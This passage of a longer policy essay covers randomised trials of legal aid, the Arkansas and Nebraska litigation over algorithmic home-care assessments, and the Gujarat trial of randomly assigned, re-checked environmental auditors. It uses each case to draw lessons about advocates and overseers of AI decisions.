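| Manhattan evictions | Staff approached them in the court queue | Almost none | 20 points fewer judgments against tenants |
| Unemployment appeals | They phoned the Bureau | None from the Bureau, but 39% found other help | No clear effect on winning; 16 days slower |
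| District Court evictions | Lawyers sought them out and screened them | Help with forms | About 33 points more kept their homes |
| Housing Court evictions | They contacted the office, which did not screen them | Help with forms and a lawyer for the day | No clear effect |

One explanation is that some offices reach people who hardly need them. Some clients will win or lose whatever a lawyer does, and only the rest can benefit. Statewide figures for Massachusetts suggest that many of the Bureau's callers were likely to win anyway. Claimants there win 47% of the appeals they bring themselves and 75% of those their employers bring. At those rates, about 57% of claimants with the trial's mix of cases would win, but 72% of the trial's claimants without an offer did. They may have had unusually strong cases or been unusually good at presenting them, though help from other sources may also have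 contributed.

In the eviction trials, the offers made a clear difference where staff sought out clients, but not where clients had to come to them. However, it is hard to identify the people who need a lawyer, as the staff in Manhattan found. The Harvard students interviewed each client by telephone, then rated the case for its strength, the preparation it needed and how well the client could assist. Adding these ratings to the analysis did not make the results more precise.

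Some tribunals also do part of a lawyer's job. In a Massachusetts unemployment appeal, a claims adjuster has already gathered documents, and the judge starts the questioning. The issues are fairly simple too, such as whether a worker had good reason to quit. But a helpful judge may not be enough, since lawyers made a large difference in the Manhattan trial even though its three judges had a reputation for helping tenants without lawyers. Perhaps a judge can explain the procedure but has no time to investigate facts such as whether the welfare agency paid the wrong landlord.

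The lawyers also differed in style. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy's slides, *Randomized Evaluation*, describe the District Court lawyers as "aggressive, confrontational, scary" and those in the Housing Court as deal-brokers. Of the 137 cases in the Housing Court trial that went to litigation, only seven had a hearing with evidence, and the parties settled nearly all the rest.

An older pair of trials suggests that a court can discourage lawyers from fighting for their clients. In 1972 Stapleton and Teitelbaum reported on offers of lawyers to young people accused of delinquency in two cities, which they called Zenith and Gotham. In Zenith the offer cut the share found delinquent from 56% to 40%. In Gotham it had no visible effect. Stapleton and Teitelbaum attributed the difference to Gotham's informal, judge-dominated procedure, which discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients'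 rights, such as the right to keep out hearsay.

An informal tribunal may therefore show no benefit from lawyers either because it already gives people what a lawyer would win for them or because it prevents lawyers from winning it. Win rates alone don't show which reason applies. The Massachusetts eviction trials also can't show which explanation matters most, because they differed in how clients arrived, what help the comparison group had, which court heard the cases and how the lawyers behaved.

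### Knowing the law or knowing the court

Sandefur (2015), in *Elements of Professional Expertise*, combined 17 studies from more than four decades, covering about 18,000 cases, to examine what lawyers contribute when they help. She concluded that they helped mostly by handling fairly simple procedures and by dealing with the people who run the court, a skill she calls relational expertise, and that their deep knowledge of the law explained little of their effect.

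In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Attorneys in civil courts make bigger impact working the system*, Sandefur explains that lawyers know which office to visit, when to go and how to phrase a request. She argues that busy eviction and immigration courts often neglect their own procedures and rules of evidence, and that a lawyer's presence can make them follow these rules because it makes everyone consider whether to apply them. Specialists without law degrees achieved less than lawyers on average, but the difference was much smaller than the one between people with lawyers and people on their own.

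So few randomised trials existed that most of the studies Sandefur combined cannot have been randomised, and selection may have inflated the advantage of having a lawyer. She compared broad ranges of results rather than calculating a single figure. Her explanation does fit the Manhattan trial. Most of its volunteers came from corporate law firms, were new to housing law, and represented only one or two tenants. Five legal aid staff who knew the court guided them through each case. A few specialists may be able to make many inexperienced helpers useful.

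An opposing lawyer's knowledge of the court can also work against one-shotters. Fleming-Klink, McCabe and Rosen (2023) describe an overburdened eviction court that relies on settlement agreements to save time. Landlords' lawyers benefit from knowing the people who work there, one of the advantages Galanter attributed to repeat players.

Liu (2016), in *How Do Lawyers' Expertise Matter in Ordinary Litigation?*, accepted that relational skill matters but called for research on when knowledge of legal doctrine makes a difference. Asylum cases may be one setting where it does. *Leveling the Odds* (2015), an analysis of American asylum decisions from 1990 to 2010, found that having no lawyer was better than having a poor one, while highly capable lawyers could even the odds. Selection is a worry here too, since people with weak claims may end up with weak lawyers. But if the finding is even partly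 right, an average effect can hide the fact that representation harms some clients.

### Objections to the trials

The offices in Massachusetts already had to turn people away, so drawing lots for legal help was less callous than it can look. The Harvard students also reported that only two or three of more than 200 eligible claimants refused to take part once they heard about the study. *The New Legal Empiricism & Its Application to Access-to-Justice Inquiries* (Greiner, 2019) argues that without such trials, lawyers and judges make decisions about people's lives on instinct. The unemployment trial supports this to some extent, because as far as Greiner and Pattanayak knew, nobody had previously suspected that an offer of a lawyer could leave a client worse off.

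Greiner and Pattanayak deny that a null result is a verdict on the lawyers' work, though lawyers might take it as one. They regard the Bureau's representation as high-quality, and even excellent lawyers cannot improve results for people who would have won anyway.

A harder objection to answer is that court records leave out much of what a client wants. A claimant may value a chance to be heard, and a tenant may feel less anxious with a lawyer present. Seron and colleagues had planned to ask tenants whether they found the process fair, but ran out of money for the survey.

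Trials of individual cases are also poorly suited to detecting systemic remedies, a limit Greiner and Pattanayak discuss. If a student had persuaded the Massachusetts agency to stop misreading one of its own rules, claimants in both groups would have won more often. The gap between their win rates would have stayed the same, so comparing those rates would not have revealed the benefit. Detecting it would require comparing agencies, or comparing periods before and after the change.

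### When there is no court

Anyone who tests an AI adviser or a human advocate for people affected by AI will face the same selection problem. People who choose to have a chatbot's answer checked may be more careful than other users, so they may do better even if the checker is useless. A developer can randomly assign access to the checker, and should count everyone given access, whether or not they use it.

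The size of the lawyers' effect is much harder to transfer. In all these trials, a court or tribunal had a file on the case and could issue a decision binding both sides. A landlord who wanted to evict a tenant had to make a claim there that the tenant could answer. People who take bad financial advice from a chatbot often have no such forum, so even a skilled advocate would have nobody with authority to persuade. The trials are more relevant to government decisions with a right of appeal, including Medicare refusals and the cuts to home care that people in Arkansas challenged in court.

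Even there, the client may have less to tell the advocate. Tenants usually know whether the heating works and what they have paid, and a lawyer can turn that into evidence. When software refuses a patient an injection, the patient may have no idea which part of the file it misread. An advocate who knows the right office and deadline would still help get the case heard, but finding the error could require medical or technical knowledge that mattered little in most of Sandefur's cases.

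The trials also measure how often tenants win, not how often the decisions are correct. Lawyers who helped every tenant equally, including those with no valid defence, would look very effective. Counting wins is a reasonable way to evaluate an advocate, but evaluating an overseer of AI also requires knowing how often its challenges are justified, which is rarely clear from court records. In an experiment, researchers can plant known errors in an AI system's answers and count how many the intermediary catches and how often it objects to correct answers.

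## Legal aid lawyers and the Arkansas home care algorithm

In January 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses to decide how many hours of home care each disabled or elderly person should get. About 8,000 people relied on the programme, ARChoices, which pays aides to help them wash, dress and eat so that they can stay out of nursing homes. It is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, a nonprofit firm, later found serious faults in the system, although they were not software experts. Kevin De Liban, who led the work, says in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) that at first the system "didn't make any sense to me".

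### Sixty answers and 23 groups

Before the change, a nurse visited each person, asked questions and set their hours of home care. Afterwards the nurse still asked more than 280 questions but had no say in the result, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' handout *ARChoices*. Only about 60 of the answers counted. They included diagnoses, treatments such as a ventilator, and scores for how much help the person needed with tasks like eating, from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence). The algorithm, called Resource Utilization Groups, worked like a flowchart, sorting each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. For some people, scoring 3 rather than 4 on a single item meant dozens fewer hours a month.

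InterRAI, a nonprofit network of health researchers, designed the tool to compare people's needs. The tool might indicate that one group needed twice as much care as another, but the state chose the actual number of hours. Legal Aid reports that the Department of Human Services (DHS), which runs ARChoices, admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers.

State officials defended the change by arguing that nurses' discretion invited favouritism. The Arkansas Department of Human Services also points out that federal officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. Some people gained hours, but a state review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours.

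Roughly 100people came to Legal Aid over about a year, and most had been getting at least 40 hours of care a week and had lost 20 to 60% of those hours. Legal Aid concluded that the most severely disabled people were losing the most, but people with large cuts were also the most likely to look for a lawyer. The cuts alone did not prove the algorithm wrong, since nurses could have been too generous.

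### An error found in court

Bradley Ledgerwood, a city councillor with cerebral palsy, had previously fought DHS over his care hours. When the state moved to cut his hours from 56 a week to 32, he contacted De Liban. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and had Alzheimer's disease, faced a cut from 46 hours to 35. In May 2016 Legal Aid sued in federal court on behalf of both. It argued that the state had no clear standards for setting hours and had not explained the cuts, so nobody could contest them properly.

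The suit nearly ended with relief for two individuals and no ruling on the system. Ledgerwood won an internal DHS appeal in June, which left him with nothing to sue over. Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that Jacobs's son then dropped her appeal to keep the case alive. DHS later argued that she would have won that appeal. She risked her own care for a ruling that could help others, until Judge D. Price Marshall Jr. barred the state from cutting her hours while the case continued.

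The lawsuit let the lawyers demand records and question officials under oath. Before that, De Liban said, nurses had blamed "the computer", and nobody had mentioned an algorithm. The director of the division that ran ARChoices and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody at DHS who could explain it. Marshall later ordered the state to repay the full cost of the depositions (sworn interviews before trial). In his fee order, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2017), he wrote that "figuring out the complicated facts in a hurry" had made several of the depositions necessary.

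The most damaging discovery came at the three-day trial in October 2016, when De Liban asked Brant Fries, the professor who had begun developing these tools in the 1980s, whether he could sort someone's assessment into a group himself. Fries looked over Jacobs's answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the state had used the wrong calculation and promised to restore her hours. Luck played a part, because De Liban had only wanted to learn which changes in her answers had caused the cut. But the check required only the client's answers and someone who could apply the rules without the state's software, and it involved no programming.

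The cause was that the state's software supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. The software also had a separate fault in the way it coded cerebral palsy. De Liban kept a list of "algorithmic absurdities", such as an assessor recording no foot problems for a person whose foot was missing. The supplier and Fries accepted some of the criticisms Lecher describes and rejected others.

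| Alleged fault | Response |
|---|---|
| The software left out diabetes | The supplier's president said the company had believed it was using the right version. Fries called the choice between versions "very, very marginal", but reported that the omission had hurt about 19% of recipients. |
| The software miscoded cerebral palsy, which mostly lowered people's hours | The supplier's president called it "an error on our part". |
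| Catching pneumonia could reduce a person's hours | Fries denied this. |
| The same person could get very different scores with no change in condition | Fries said studies suggested this was rare. |

In a programme of 8,000 people, 19% is about 1,500. The diabetes omission is less clearly an error than that figure suggests, because New York deliberately used the same version and Fries judged the alternative only "slightly better" for Arkansas. The cerebral palsy fault, which affected hundreds of people, is the firmest finding because the company responsible admitted it.

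Marshall rejected the claim that the state lacked clear standards, which he called "the core of the case". He ruled for Jacobs only on the notice she had received, not on either fault, so DHS could not cut her hours until it explained why. She died eleven days after the ruling. DHS also had to expand its notices, and it began listing which of a person's answers had changed since the previous year.

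People could still lose care after the state improved its notices. Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy and could not get out of bed without an aide. The state cut her care from 56 hours a week to 32, restored the hours after the ruling, then cut them again once it had changed its notices.

Legal Aid asked the state to pay for about 758 hours of work at $200 an hour, and Marshall awarded half. Few families could have spent $150,000 to defend eleven hours of care a week.

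### Five months without the algorithm

In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six other recipients sued in state court, this time over how Arkansas had adopted the algorithm. Judge Wendell Griffen soon barred DHS from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the state's highest court upheld that order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Arkansas Supreme Court, 2017).

On 14 May 2018 Griffen ruled that DHS had failed to give the public adequate notice of the change because it had not described how significant the change was. He barred DHS from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The decision was about public notice rather than the algorithm's accuracy, so the state could lawfully bring back the same formula by announcing it correctly.

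DHS first proposed an emergency rule, which a committee of legislators approved the same week, as reported in *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2018). State law allows such rules without public notice when there is an imminent danger to public health. DHS argued that Griffen's order had created the emergency by leaving the department no way to assess anyone. De Liban replied that nurses could set the hours again, as they had before 2016.

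Griffen suspended the emergency rule and held DHS in contempt for "willful defiance" of his order. As a penalty, he told it to publish figures on the people it had not reassessed and give their names and contact details to him and De Liban. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two in April 2019 because the majority thought an emergency rule satisfied Griffen's order. The chief justice disagreed, noting that DHS had not shown that it had even asked federal officials whether it could use another method.

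The ban had ended long before then. After DHS sought public comments, held five hearings and adopted a permanent rule, Griffen let it use the algorithm again on 8 October 2018. DHS faced a backlog of almost 2,400 applications for care and more than 2,800 recipients who were overdue for their annual assessment.

In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, a member of the Legal Aid team writes that a court threw the algorithm out. This describes the May ruling but omits the October order that lifted the ban. DHS stopped using the algorithm only after legislators approved a different method in December, which it adopted the next month. The writer also credits news coverage with making the state fix errors and putting pressure on legislators. Advocates have an interest in believing this, but internal emails that Lecher saw provide some support. One official argued that compensating people for the cerebral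 palsy fault would "place DHS on the right side of the story".

### The replacement and the second suit

Under the system that began in January 2019, a nurse from Optum asks the questions, an algorithm determines whether the person is eligible, and a state nurse draws up a care plan. Some people who would previously have lost some of their hours of care now lost all of them. According to DHS figures in Arkansas Business, the department refused 17% of 2,431 existing recipients and 33% of 1,207 new applicants. It later found that nearly 150 of the people it had refused were eligible.

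Legal Aid's next suit was about recipients' care during appeals. Under Medicaid rules, recipients who appeal within ten days of a notice keep their care until the hearing. In *Elder v. Putnam* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021), the three plaintiffs alleged that DHS's computers cut care by the tenth day anyway, unless staff in several offices completed paperwork and entered changes by hand. The judge refused to dismiss the case. DHS received Ginger Elder's appeal by 25 March 2019 and ended her care that day, leaving her without it for two months.

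Legal Aid had warned DHS about the problem at least 18 times since 2016, according to the group's announcement *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements*. States are usually immune from federal claims for damages, and their officials are personally liable only if they violate clearly established rights. In December 2022 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously that the claims against the officials could go ahead, and the two sides settled in 2023.

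The $460,000 settlement covered compensation and Legal Aid's costs. DHS also agreed to correct its appeal procedures, train staff, give people longer to appeal without losing care, report regularly to Legal Aid and meet with it every quarter. Those terms applied to all of the roughly 11,000 people then in ARChoices.

This was the most complete systemic remedy in the dispute, and no one had to prove a score wrong to get it. The lawyers had a clear rule, dates showing that DHS had broken it, and years of contact with the department that a single recipient could not have had.

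### What compelled evidence could and could not do

The 100 people who approached Legal Aid were only about one in forty of those who had lost hours. The power to compel evidence partly made up for this, because one client's file exposed a fault that affected many other people. But finding the fault did not ensure that they would benefit. In the emails Lecher saw, officials suggested that people who had not appealed had waived their right to contest the cuts. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software fault that DHS itself had missed.

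Appeals inside DHS rarely succeeded. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural arguments. Appellants could in principle see their whole file and summon witnesses, but few would have known that they needed to call the tool's designer. Richard Eppink, a lawyer in the Idaho case described earlier, said that officials hearing appeals there considered themselves unqualified to question the formula's results.

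Court powers also had limits. They could not recover the data DHS had lost, and the two sides agreed to an order restricting the use of confidential material from the state, which may have made that material harder to share with others. Access and technical understanding did not lead directly to a remedy either, since the lawyers lost their main claim even though they exposed the wrong calculation at trial.

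Legal Aid was loyal to its clients, whose interests differed from those of other people who needed home care. During the ban, the seven plaintiffs already had care and a court order protecting it. The 2,400 applicants in the backlog had neither, and some may have preferred a flawed assessment to none. People whose hours the algorithm had raised also had something to lose. The delay was not necessarily the lawyers' fault, since they maintained that nurses could do the assessments. Still, the statewide order affected thousands of people who had not chosen Legal Aid to represent them.

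### A similar tool in Nebraska

De Liban is now president of TechTonic Justice, a nonprofit that combines lawsuits against harmful uses of AI with community organising and public education. In May 2026 it joined two other groups in backing a case that Legal Aid of Nebraska had brought for Nicholas Bessey, a man with developmental disabilities. Nebraska had introduced an InterRAI assessment in 2025 to set care budgets. The assessment cut Bessey's budget by 35%, although his condition had not improved, according to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026).

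His family received a notice that gave no dollar amount and said his level "has not changed", although his yearly budget was about to fall from roughly $194,000 to $126,000. At a hearing in January, the family disputed answers, including those on his health conditions, medication and need for help with meals. The state upheld the cut because the family had not shown that correcting any answer would change his funding. But Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026) alleges that the state has never disclosed how answers translate into funding. If so, the family had to prove that an error affected his funding without knowing how the state calculated it.

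Other families have had the same problem. Curt Safranek listed 49 issues and errors in his son's assessment, which had left his son 0.01 points short of a higher level of funding. Officials corrected several answers, but the score did not change. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that nearly 600 Nebraskans lost funding and that 238 families had appealed by the end of January 2026. The state had closed 107 of those appeals without reversing any decisions. It said it had adjusted some assessments before a hearing and counted those cases as withdrawn or dismissed.

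The large number of appeals suggests that reach is less of a problem in Nebraska than it was in Arkansas, where families' main difficulty was also finding out how the scoring worked. The state can also point to benefits. About a quarter of the roughly 3,400 people already in the programme moved to a higher level of funding, and 717 more people gained access to services.

Bessey's lawyers ask the court to bar Nebraska from using the assessment until the state publishes proper rules, to restore services the state has cut, and to protect anyone whose funding rose. Even if the court agrees, Nebraska could then publish the rules and resume, as Arkansas did. Publication would at least let families work out which answers affect the result. In April 2026, Nebraska's legislature separately required training for assessors and a supervisor's review of any assessment that lowers a person's level of funding.

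TechTonic Justice can carry what De Liban learned about these tools from one state to the next, the kind of advantage Galanter thought one-shotters lacked. Court rulings are harder to transfer, because several of the claims in Nebraska rest on that state's own laws. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* argues that one lawyer cannot keep pace with a national rollout, and that the rules protecting people on benefits are enforced only when somebody sues.

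## Environmental auditors in Gujarat and the question of who pays

Audits can find faults before anyone sues, because auditors visit on a schedule rather than waiting for a complaint. But auditors may be loyal to the organisation they inspect, since it usually chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the environmental regulator changed that arrangement at 233 industrial plants and left it unchanged at 240 others. People who live near such plants cannot tell what is coming out of a chimney or drain, so they depend on an auditor they did not hire.

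### How overseers come to serve the companies they check

A company that picks its own auditor may not need to bribe it for a favourable report, because an auditor who wants the same job next year already has a reason to please the company. Employers in New York City who commission bias audits of their hiring software create the same conflict, as do AI developers who pay their evaluators.

Public officials are not paid by the companies they regulate, but they may hope to work for them later. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, consider regulators who treat a firm leniently in the hope of a well-paid job there. The two sides need no explicit agreement that investigators could expose, because both know how the industry has treated lenient officials in the past. Banning such moves could end this form of capture, but companies would lose useful expertise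 and governments might have to pay officials more.

Overseers can also depend on a company for information. The Arkansas officials who could not explain their own home care algorithm could hardly question its supplier. An overseer who learns about a system mainly from the people who built it may come to share their view of its faults. Max Bazerman and his colleagues argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, auditors may bias their reports without meaning to, and penalties may do little to prevent this.

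Capture can begin even earlier, when governments write the rules. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Like Galanter, he reasoned from what each side has at stake. American quotas on imported oil cost the public about $5 billion a year, and he thought informed voters would have rejected them in a direct vote. But each voter lost too little to study the issue, while a large industry had enough at stake to campaign against politicians who refused it favours.

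Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states set tighter weight limits for trucks where railways carried freight over shorter distances, the routes where trucks competed with them most. His theory did less well at predicting when states would begin to license occupations, and more than half of those estimates were not statistically significant. An essay in ProMarket for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article argues that he overclaimed. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but it suggests a remedy. Stigler thought preaching to the commissioners who regulated railways and trucking was useless, and he wanted their rewards to be "unrelated to their services to the carriers".

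### When a false report pays

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole put the problem into a model with three parties. A principal, such as a regulator, wants to know something about an agent, such as a factory, and hires a supervisor to find out. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence against the agent and can either report it or hide it. If hiding it is worth S to the agent, the agent will pay up to S for silence. Secret payments are risky and often take clumsy forms, such as favours, so the supervisor values each unit the agent spends at only k, a number between 0 and 1. The principal can prevent collusion by making sure that

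w ≥ kS,

where w is what the supervisor loses by hiding the evidence, either in missed bonuses or in expected penalties. Honesty must be worth at least as much to the supervisor as the largest bribe the agent would pay.

A regulator can therefore raise w, lower S, or lower k by making secret deals harder. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) examines lowering S, and shows that a government worried about capture will reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from regulation. But smaller fines for pollution would give factories less reason to clean up as well as less reason to bribe an auditor.

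Repeat business gives auditors another reason to lie, even if nobody offers a bribe, because an honest report can lose them a client. Suppose an auditor earns 10,000 a year from a factory and expects five more years of business. An unfavorable report brings a 60% chance of losing the client, an expected loss of 30,000. If a false report carries a 5% chance of a 100,000 penalty, lying costs only 5,000 on average, so the auditor is 25,000 better off lying. To reverse this with penalties alone, the regulator would have to catch more than 30% of false reports or raise the penalty above 600,000.

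| Arrangement | Fees lost by reporting honestly | Expected penalty for lying |
|---|---|---|
| The factory chooses its auditor | 60% × 5 × 10,000 = 30,000 | 5% × 100,000 = 5,000 |
| The factory chooses, but only two more years are possible | 60% × 2 × 10,000 = 12,000 | 5,000 |
| The regulator assigns auditors at random | 0 | 5,000 |
| Random assignment, and a 20% chance that someone re-measures | 0 | 20% × 100,000 = 20,000 |

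Under random assignment, the factory cannot dismiss its auditor, so the auditor no longer loses fees by reporting honestly. The factory can still offer a bribe. Suppose a false report would save the factory 24,000 and secrecy halves the value of any bribe, so kS is 12,000. An expected penalty of 5,000 is then too small to prevent a deal, but 20,000 is enough.

### Gujarat's audits before the trial

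Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because inspections had failed to control pollution. The regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's emissions and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

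The safeguards were strict on paper. Each audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could examine the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could revoke a firm's certificate for an inaccurate report and could close a plant that filed no report.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that disclosed their audit fees reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings. The regulator made little use of reports it did not trust, and industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

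### Four changes at once

The trial covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants in the treatment group, and a central fund paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

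Engineering colleges then checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and tested for the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges were certified to audit only a different class of plant, so they did not compete for the auditors' clients.

In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant they took the gap between the auditor's reading and the college's, and divided it by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings. They averaged these gaps separately for water and air, then weighted the two averages equally. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

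Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors at those plants did not know this might happen, and the regulator never saw the results. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

### What happened to the reports

Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just under the legal limit. For airborne particles, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within it and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit.

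Duflo and colleagues considered two other explanations for the cluster of reported readings near the limit, but under either one the true readings would have clustered there too, and they did not. Plants might have cut pollution just enough to comply, or industry might have persuaded the government to set a limit that most plants could just meet, which would be regulatory capture as Stigler described it. Auditors even reported some very clean plants as close to the limit, perhaps because making up an unremarkable number was cheaper than taking a sample.

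| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 83% | 68% |
| Gap between reported and actual compliance, late in year two | 29 points | 5 points |
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to colleges | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still placed too many plants just under the limit for particles.

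The improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole trial, firms working under both were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant complied under the new system than under the old one. When the researchers compared each firm's readings with the colleges' measurements, the difference was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

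This result is evidence against the idea that auditors are unable to be impartial, but it does not settle the question. An auditor who visits a plant three days a year has weaker ties to it than an accountant has to a company after handling its books for a decade.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A standard deviation is large here. For one common measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment, compared with a limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

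A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 0.5% or 1% of readings shrinks the estimated reduction to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine, because the plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which also had the most to fear from the regulator. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Honest reporting seems to have reduced pollution only where plants expected serious punishment. An auditor's loyalty therefore does little for the people living nearby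 unless a regulator acts on the findings.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They stressed that these figures were tentative and depended on strong assumptions, especially about the harm pollution does.

### Which changes mattered

The trial measured the effect of the whole package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected them to depend on one another. Without re-measurement, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. With re-measurement alone, they would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants would still choose whom to hire. Random assignment would not be enough either if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

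In the first year, before the researchers added the bonus for accuracy, auditors in the treatment group already reported more pollution than those in the control group, so the first three changes had some effect on their own. When the bonus began, reported pollution in the treatment group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, which suggests that the bonus also had an effect. However, the researchers did not introduce the bonus at random, so this estimate assumes that nothing else affected the two groups differently at the same time.

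The evidence that re-measurement mattered by itself is weaker. Auditors working under the old system reported more accurately at their remaining plants after a college checked one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

Higher income alone is an unlikely explanation, since a firm working under both systems could have spent the extra money on better work at all the plants it audited. The new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the average price under the old system, while an auditor who had previously measured nothing would need about 26,000 more to do the job properly. Many auditors would still have made more money by filing false reports if they had expected no consequences.

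### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and many are paid by the companies whose debt they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. This is the repeat-business term in the example above, although the researchers could not randomly assign who paid. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored complex debt products judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. The size of the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

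There have been similar proposals for auditing company accounts. When the US Congress tightened the rules for auditors in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Gujarat's experience suggests that regular changes might not have been enough, because the state already limited auditors to three years in a row and many of their reports were still too favourable. In the example, an auditor who can expect only two more years of fees still gains by lying, and a lenient auditor can also attract other clients.

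Assigning auditors at random every year could work poorly for large companies, since an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for these companies. They also mention evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so some plants must have wanted an honest report. They still think it unwise to rely on reputation, because recent American history suggested that even a few large firms with reputations to protect would not report reliably without oversight.

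### India's national rules

The economists took their recommendations to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the trial. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules in August that call for auditors to be assigned at random. The rules also forbid auditors to accept gifts from the companies they inspect or to audit their own earlier work.

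The rules are less definite about the rest of the Gujarat package. They leave the auditors' fee and how it is paid to later guidelines. A designated agency must monitor auditors' performance, but the clause assigning this task does not mention re-measurement. The list of auditors' duties also includes audits assigned by a company, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. If companies can still choose and pay auditors for some of this work, auditors will again have a reason to please them.

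People living near a plant may never see its audit report. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students in Law and Other Things, points out that the rules require a public register of auditors but not publication of their findings. An auditor who discloses confidential information without permission commits professional misconduct. The students also object that a government official's report overrides an auditor's if the two conflict, which they think leaves audits with only an advisory role. The override could correct a dishonest audit, but officials could also use it to suppress accurate findings.

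### If nobody can agree on the right reading

Gujarat's regulator could catch false reports because pollution has an agreed measure. Two competent people who sample the same drain at about the same time with the same equipment should get similar results. Many AI outputs have no such measure. If software refuses a patient an injection, two competent doctors may disagree about whether the refusal was right, so a second reviewer can't easily tell whether the first was dishonest or honestly held a different opinion.

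Suppose an honest reviewer of such refusals agrees with a second reviewer 80% of the time, and a dishonest one, who approves every refusal, agrees 40% of the time. If the second reviewer re-checks 20% of the cases and the first is fined 100,000 for each disagreement, the dishonest reviewer expects to pay 12,000 per case, but even the honest one expects to pay 4,000. Lying therefore costs only 8,000 more than honesty, compared with 20,000 when the re-check is always right. That no longer outweighs the bribe worth 12,000 in the earlier example.

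Scoring reviewers over many cases would reduce the effect of chance, much as the Gujarat bonus averaged across several pollutants. It would not remove a bias that both reviewers share, so if they trained at the same insurer or use the same AI model, they may agree and both be wrong. Reviewers whose pay depends on agreement would also have a reason to guess what the second reviewer will think rather than give their own opinion.

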